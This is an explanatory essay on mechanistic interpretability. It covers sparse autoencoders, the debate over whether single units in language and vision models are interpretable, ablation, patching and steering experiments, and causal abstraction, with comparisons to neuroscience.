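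Researchers try to recover such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released that year. An SAE rebuilds a list of activations *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions *d*ᵢ:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

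Each *f*ᵢ is zero or positive, and the SAE computes it from *x* with a weighted sum followed by the usual nonlinear step. Training chooses the directions and weights to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The second term encourages the SAE to rebuild each *x* from only a few directions. Anthropic calls these learned directions "features", so the word here refers to parts of the network.

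As with the lasso, the preference for few features comes from the researcher, not the data. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that an SAE can yield coarser or finer features depending on the experimenters' choices, and that researchers have no principled way to decide which set is right. They doubt there has to be a single right set.

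Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token, and together they reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features that the researchers interpreted therefore left out as much as 35% of the variance.

### Are the features different from the units?

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the SAE's features merely duplicated the model's own units. They took a random sample of features from the smallest SAE and correlated each with every unit in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching unit had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

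This shows that most SAE features aren't copies of single units, but the units could still be easy to understand. If a feature is the sum of 12 uncorrelated, equally variable units, its correlation with each unit is only 0.29, even if every unit has a clear meaning.

Templeton and colleagues therefore compared how well descriptions predicted the activations of 100 random features and 100 random units. They used much the same method as Bills and colleagues. Claude 3 Opus wrote the descriptions, then used them to predict activations on other text. The features scored significantly higher on average.

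They also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a description fitted the text that activated a feature, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. They call this specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature fires. Pohl and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, based on information. Features again did better than units. For four features they examined closely, the descriptions fitted text that caused strong activations very well and text that caused weak ones less well. One feature fired strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

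Measuring whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present was harder, and many of the GPT-2 XL descriptions failed on this point. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, and found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the start of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

The researchers' most convincing tests of selectivity used examples chosen to separate rival descriptions. One feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, and on an attempt to divide by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. These results rule out "Python", "spelling mistakes" and "spelling mistakes in code", and leave "errors in code" as a much better description. When they changed the feature's activation directly, the model's output changed in ways that fitted the description.

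An explanation also has to score better than a suitable baseline. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using the standard analysis of the time. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that SAEs and other popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the apparent meaning must come from the text or the method. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, much as vision researchers compare a trained network with an untrained one.

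### The return to single units

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on single units too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the units in a language model's MLP layers, which earlier studies had called polysemantic, are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of these units are understandable as they stand. Many units in current models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts the two directions, or "poles", separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

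The contrast with the 1.7% of units from 2023 is less dramatic than it looks. Cammarata, who started the earlier project, studied a newer model with better tools, split each unit in two, and asked whether its responses made sense together. The 2023 figure is the share of units whose descriptions predicted most of the variance in their activations. A unit that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines could easily pass Cammarata's test and fail the older one. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing".

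Cammarata attributes much of the remaining untidiness to how units develop in training. For example, one unit first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is a reasonable extension of the last, but someone who saw only the strongest examples from the trained model might find the combination arbitrary.

### How researchers score descriptions now

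Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give the technical evidence to go with Cammarata's essay, from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each unit and wrote a description, which the researchers scored in several ways:

| Test | What another model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decides whether the unit fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
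| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token, in the range of strong activations | Restores 73% of the restorable damage from switching the unit off |
| Input synthesis | Writes text meant to activate the unit | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

Detection is the least demanding test. Random text seldom contains near misses such as "2001", so the explanation "years 2000 and 2001" would score almost perfectly for a unit that fires only on "2000". Input synthesis tests only the unit's strongest activations, as does the search for the image that most excites a neuron.

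The simulation test improves on a plain correlation because a mistake counts for more when the rest of the model depends on the activation. Switching a unit off makes the model predict text slightly worse, and the test measures how much of that loss the simulated activations reverse. In the example with days of the week and prices, leaving out the prices would lower the score only a little if weak activations didn't affect later layers, and a lot if they did.

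Tigges and colleagues found evidence that weak activations matter less than strong ones. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the layers they studied, the model's average prediction error (its "loss") rose by only 2.9%. If that holds for most units, the poor fit of descriptions across the full range of activations (a correlation of 0.24) is less worrying than it looks.

The result doesn't fully carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units that had to stay on fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The largest model also needed about twenty times as many active units per token as the smallest, so explaining one of its predictions would involve many more units.

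A description's average accuracy on ordinary text may also hide errors in the cases that matter most. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate what it will do in situations unlike its training data. Accurate predictions on random passages don't show that a description will hold in those situations, just as accurate predictions on photographs don't show that a model of V1 will hold for other kinds of images.

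### What a unit adds to the model

The debate about units and SAE features is mainly about where a network's representations are. Williams and colleagues borrow philosophy's distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, what it represents. If Cammarata is right, single units are often good vehicles. The finding that 90% of poles have one main function doesn't by itself show what any of them represents.

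Some activations of Cammarata's *Titanic* unit seemed unrelated to the ship until Cammarata looked at the text that followed. The unit was often firing because the next word was "boat". The automated tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. The explanations "the passage is about the *Titanic*" and "the next word is likely to be 'boat'" attribute different contents to the unit, but they predict the same activations in many passages.

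In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes units fire and what they contribute. Each unit multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. They interpreted this list with the J-lens. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, the J-lens measures how small changes inside the model affect later activity and averages the results over many positions in text, some of which add a good deal of noise.

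One unit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the unit doesn't mention John. Judged by its inputs, the unit mixes computer security with the Bible, but its contribution is the same in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding concerns what a unit adds on one occasion, so it doesn't show that 99% of units have a single meaning. But it does undermine the inference from a mixed list of inputs to a mixed representation.

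A unit's effect on the output is more direct evidence of what it represents than the inputs that activate it, at least on accounts that tie content to use. The unit promotes "John" whether the text is about a password cracker or an evangelist, so it probably doesn't represent either of them, and the name is a better candidate. Training also gives the unit something like a function, because it adjusted the model's weights to predict the next token. If the unit promotes "John" where the right answer is "James", we can call that an error instead of expanding the content to include whatever activated the unit.

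The J-lens reading doesn't settle whether the unit represents a person's name, a particular string of letters, or the prediction that "John" comes next. To test whether it represents only the prediction, a researcher could change the unit's activation while the model works out the last letter of the evangelist's name. If later layers use the unit's output to arrive at "n", the unit does more than make "John" a likelier next word.

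## What do interventions add in an artificial network?

In an artificial network, a researcher can easily change one unit's activation partway through a computation, leave the other units alone, and follow the effect through every later layer. By contrast, when Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated area MT, the current excited many neighbouring cells, and nobody could trace every route from those cells to the monkey's eyes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the network researcher to a physicist who could measure and move each atom at will. They add that such access isn't yet understanding, because a complete list of weights doesn't show which quantities the network computes with them.

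### Removing, swapping and steering one unit

Suppose an image classifier answers "person" when a score exceeds 5. The score is 2*h* + *k*, where *h* and *k* are the activations of two units. A portrait gives *h* = 4 and *k* = 1, so the score is 9. A teapot gives *h* = 0 and *k* = 1, so the score is 1. A researcher who suspects that *h* signals a face can intervene on it in three ways:

1. **Ablation** fixes the unit's activation, usually at zero, so that it no longer depends on the image. For the portrait, the score falls from 9 to 1 and the network no longer answers "person".
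2. **Activation patching** swaps in a value from another input. The researcher runs the portrait, stores *h* = 4, then runs the teapot with 4 in place of the unit's own 0. The score rises from 1 to 9, and the network calls the teapot a person.
3. **Steering** adds a chosen amount to the activation. Adding 3 to *h* for the teapot gives a score of 7, which is also enough for "person".

### Selective units and important units

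Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used ablation to find out whether the units with the clearest preferences matter most. They measured a unit's preference with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

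Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time (whole feature maps in convolutional networks) and measured how much the network's error rose. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In one that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relation. The team warned that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that excite a unit most, may be misleading. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, also found that ablating highly selective units did damage only in some cases, and little even then.

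Work on networks that generate pictures of scenes seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that switching small sets of units on or off added or removed objects, and that the changes adapted to the rest of the scene. The effects were strong enough for users to paint objects into a picture by activating units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and a 2018 study by the same group as evidence that some interpretable units have functional roles.

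The two sets of results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Suppose that ablating a unit cuts a classifier's accuracy on one class from 80% to 20%. If there are 1,000 classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points, and the unit looks unimportant. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes a study in which Zhou and colleagues measured the damage class by class and found that accuracy on particular classes depends mostly on a few units.

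The selectivity index also understates the selectivity of units that respond to a feature several classes share. In a network with ten classes, four of them furry animals, a perfect fur detector might average 9 for each furry class and 0 for the rest. Its μ_rest would then be 3 and its selectivity only 0.5, though removing it could still reduce accuracy on all four furry classes. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they tested selectivity for classes, not features.

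A third reason is that similar units can stand in for one another. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) therefore silenced whole groups of units in their study, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained a network on unlabeled photographs, added a readout that named objects, and found the units that responded more to faces, scenes, bodies or written words. Silencing all the face-selective units lowered accuracy by 53.2 percentage points on the ten classes with the largest drops. Silencing the scene-selective units left accuracy on the same ten classes almost unchanged (+2.4 points). Random groups of the same size produced no such pattern.

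In that network, the more a class normally activated a group of units, the worse the network became at recognizing that class when the group was silenced (average correlation −0.57). However, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the most active features came to work against the classification, and other features drove it.

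Language models show the same redundancy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that separates function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating this unit barely changed the model's predictions, because many other units carry the same distinction. The paper recommends removing the feature's direction from the whole layer, which removes the feature from all those units at once.

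Whether a unit has a counterpart in another network may predict its importance better than its selectivity does. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched units between two small language models, then silenced the matched units in one model, about 7% of its total. This made the model's predictions much worse than silencing the same number of unmatched units from the same layers did.

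Hu and colleagues also cite Dipani and Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, as evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor indicator of its importance for the task. But the "lesions" in that study removed category-selective units from the predictors in an encoding model of human fMRI responses, not from the running network. Prediction hardly worsened, while a model that used only those units predicted substantially worse. The result shows that other units carry enough information to predict responses in the fusiform face area, but not whether the network needs its face-selective units to recognise anything.

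Their comparison of response patterns bears more directly on labels. Averaged over the face area, responses to 515 photographs correlated at 0.98 between people after correction for noise. When a network's face-selective units replaced the second person, the correlation was 0.32 lower for even the best of 35 networks. The units' responses differed more between human and animal faces than the face area's did, and very different units qualified as "face-selective" depending on which set of test images was used. Units can therefore matter to a network's recognition of faces, as in Prince and colleagues' experiment, without responding to images as the brain's face area does.

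### Information, use and misrepresentation

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi pair each criterion with a test, and the unit *h* passes all three:

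| Criterion | Test | Result for unit *h* |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe (a small decoding model) to predict the property from the activations | 4 for the portrait and 0 for the teapot, so a probe can tell them apart |
| Use | Remove the information and see whether performance falls | With *h* at 0, the network misses the person |
| Misrepresentation | Patch in activations from an input that has the property, and see whether the network treats the new input as having it | With *h* at 4, the network calls the teapot a person |

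Suppose a third unit also has an activation of 4 for portraits and 0 for teapots, but all its outgoing connections have a weight of zero. It passes the first test but fails the others. Real networks contain milder versions of this. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that accurately read a property from a direction in activation space, even though steering the model along that direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour.

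The criteria require the kind of evidence that stimulation provided in area MT. The third test is the least secure. It shows that a researcher can make the network give a wrong answer, but the unit's state is wrong only if an activation of 4 is supposed to mean "face". If it means "face or patched-in value", the unit's state is not an error.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

One way to justify such an assumption is to show what job the unit does in the whole computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out a theory of when a network carries out a given algorithm. Their example comes from research on animals and children. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation, which they do if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm for the task uses three variables:

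- *B*₁: does the first pair match?
- *B*₂: does the second pair match?
- *C*: do *B*₁ and *B*₂ have the same answer?

Here is a slightly simplified version of their network, in which each object *x* is either 0 or 1:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

*y* = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄) + max(0, *h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)

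An output of *y* = 0 means "yes". If the first pair matches, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0, and if it doesn't, one of them is 1. So *h*₁ and *h*₂ together correspond to *B*₁, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ to *B*₂.

Correct answers alone wouldn't show that the network works this way, since a table listing the answer to every input would also give them. The test is an interchange intervention, which patches in everything that corresponds to one variable of the algorithm. Take the input 1, 1, 0, 1, and replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values from the input 1, 0, 0, 0:

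| Run | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | *y* | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | No | Match, no match: no |
| Input 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | No | No match, match: no |
| First input, with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the second | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes | No match, no match: yes |

Neither input gives "yes" on its own, but the algorithm predicts "yes" for the mixture, and the network outputs "yes". The 16 possible inputs form 256 ordered pairs, and the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for every pair. Geiger and colleagues call this causal abstraction, meaning that changing the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

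No single unit passes this test. In the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0, neither pair matches, so swapping the answer to *B*₁ between them should make no difference. But replacing only *h*₁ in the first input with its value from the second sets both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 0, and the network's answer changes from "yes" to "no". Ablating *h*₁ would have shown that it matters, but the swaps also show that it encodes the answer to *B*₁ only together with *h*₂.

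If the second pair of inputs stands for two facial expressions, Geiger and colleagues say that *h*₃ and *h*₄ together represent whether the expressions are the same. On their account, the two units get this content from their causal role, given that the inputs and outputs already have contents. The theory doesn't explain how the inputs and outputs get theirs.

In trained networks, the algorithm's variables seldom correspond to groups of units. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers found no suitable grouping in a network trained on this task, but did find the algorithm after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. Interventions can distinguish the right directions from the wrong ones, because swapping activations along a wrong direction has the wrong effect on the output. Encoding models can't make this distinction, because a rotated set of features predicts a neuron exactly as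 well as the original set.

### The trouble with flexible translations

A rotation is a fairly simple way to map a network onto an algorithm. If researchers can use any map at all, the theory may no longer identify which algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that a network then counts as carrying out every algorithm for its task, provided it is large enough and loses almost no information between layers. Encoding models with very flexible maps have the same problem.

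Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that works out whether the first pair matches, and separately works out the final answer from all four inputs. The rest of the circuit doesn't use the first result. But comparing the two results always shows whether the second pair matches, so a researcher can define *B*₂ as that comparison. If the researcher also uses some complicated rewiring as the interventions, the circuit counts as carrying out the three-step algorithm, though most people would say it doesn't.

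They reply that the circuit does carry out the algorithm in a minimal sense, but that saying so doesn't explain much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child really uses the three-step algorithm, they should succeed with arrows too. Failure would show that the child's internal state represents at most sameness of expression, not sameness in general. An artificial translation that fits the known cases gives no reason to expect success on new ones.

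The reply also helps with misrepresentation. Suppose a network follows the three-step algorithm except for one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as matching. A more complicated algorithm with the exception written in would fit the network perfectly, and by that standard the network never makes a mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm. It may predict the network's behaviour better in general, and a larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it. Both reasons are sensible, but they come from outside the intervention, because the swaps alone can't determine which algorithm sets the standard.

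### What an effect leaves open

An intervention can mislead by putting the network into a state that never occurs normally. In the small network above, *h*₁ and *h*₂ can't both be 1, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ can't both be positive. A researcher could still produce that state by patching *h*₁ from one input and *h*₂ from another, since each value is normal on its own. A correct analysis would then seem to fail, because the two units are equal, which should mean "match", but the network answers "no" even when the second pair matches too.

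The results of ablation also depend on the value that replaces the original activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing feature maps at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. Researchers usually address this problem by patching in values from real inputs, all taken from the same run. This keeps the patched part normal, though its combination with the rest of the network may still be new. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of method as part of the evidence, because results can depend on how a researcher corrupts the input and measures the effect.

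Backup pathways cause the opposite problem by making an important unit seem to do nothing. When researchers ablate attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words), later parts of the model partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies between inputs. Damage can also make a part seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches where sudden silencing immediately disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits that can function without the region.

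Combining interventions can distinguish these cases. In mice preparing a movement, silencing the relevant area in one hemisphere disturbed activity there, but the activity quickly recovered. It did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement when the area was silenced in both hemispheres, so each side could evidently restore the other. In an artificial network, a researcher can likewise ablate units in pairs, or hold the later layers at their original values so that they can't compensate.

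A unit may be necessary for a network as currently trained without being necessary for the task. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) concludes from driving and suppressing a network's face-selective units that they are both necessary and sufficient for it to perceive faces. But when Miao (2025) permanently disrupted specialised units in other networks and then retrained the networks, their performance returned.

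Even a large and specific effect can be consistent with several labels. In Prince and colleagues' face lesion, the most impaired classes included several breeds of dog and objects usually photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The photographs had no "face" class. The units might represent faces, heads with two dark eyes, or a texture common to skin and fur, and each label predicts roughly this damage. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from its causal role, which requires predictions that rival accounts don't share. A researcher could patch activations from a hairless dog, a furry cushion and a face with its eyes covered into these units, and see which of them makes the network's output indicate a face.

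Some philosophers would object that none of this establishes a function, because on backward-looking theories a part's function depends on what selection or learning favoured it for doing. A person can write the small matching network by hand, and it passes every swap without having learned anything. A harder case is a unit that stays at zero on every training input but happens to have a strong connection to the answer "person". Steering the unit changes the answer, although training never shaped the connection for that purpose.

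The second case is less of a problem than it looks, because the unit carries no information about people in normal use and so fails Harding's first criterion. In the first case, the person who wrote the network gave its parts their jobs, as a designer does with a doorbell. A trained network also has a history, because training strengthens a connection when doing so reduces error. A researcher could therefore check whether a unit came to signal faces because that helped the network name people. Few researchers who study single units check this. Without that check, interventions support claims only about what a unit does now, which is enough for forward-looking theories of function and for Harding's criteria.

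### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks into three kinds, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which evidence for one kind of claim can't establish a claim of the next kind. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If activations in one layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. To say that the layer affects refusal, the researcher has to change the activations and observe more or fewer refusals. Even this doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model. The third kind of claim concerns a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a request that it granted.

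By this standard, a written description that predicts a unit's activations on new text is evidence of the first kind, however high its score. Combined with the distinctions that Hu and colleagues draw, the scheme gives roughly the following guide for a unit that someone has labelled "face":

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| The label predicts the unit's activations on new images | The unit's activity goes along with faces in images of this kind | The network uses the unit |
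| Ablating the unit harms recognition of people | The network depends on the unit, for these images and this ablation | The unit's job is to signal faces |
| Ablating the unit changes nothing | The network can do without this unit here | The network doesn't use the information the unit carries |
| Patching the unit from a portrait makes the network report a person | The unit's value can change the answer in the direction the label implies | "Face" is a better label than "eyes" or "skin" |
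| Swaps chosen to separate rival labels all come out as "face" implies | The unit has the role of signalling faces in the cases tested | It has that role for unfamiliar images, or in other networks |

Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases largely unverifiable without controlled data in which someone has varied the relevant concepts. That seems too pessimistic for claims about an exact change, because a researcher can rerun the same request with the unit at 4 instead of 0 and observe the result. Their view is fair for claims about concepts. To find out what the chatbot would have done had it "recognised the request as harmful", the researcher first has to know which activations amount to recognising harm, and a label with a good score doesn't establish that.

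Hu and colleagues add that a mechanism found in a network is at first only a hypothesis about anything outside it, including the brain. If swaps showed that a classifier uses its high-low frequency detectors to signal boundaries, physiologists could test whether exciting the similar cells in mouse V1 makes the mouse behave as though it saw a boundary where there is none.
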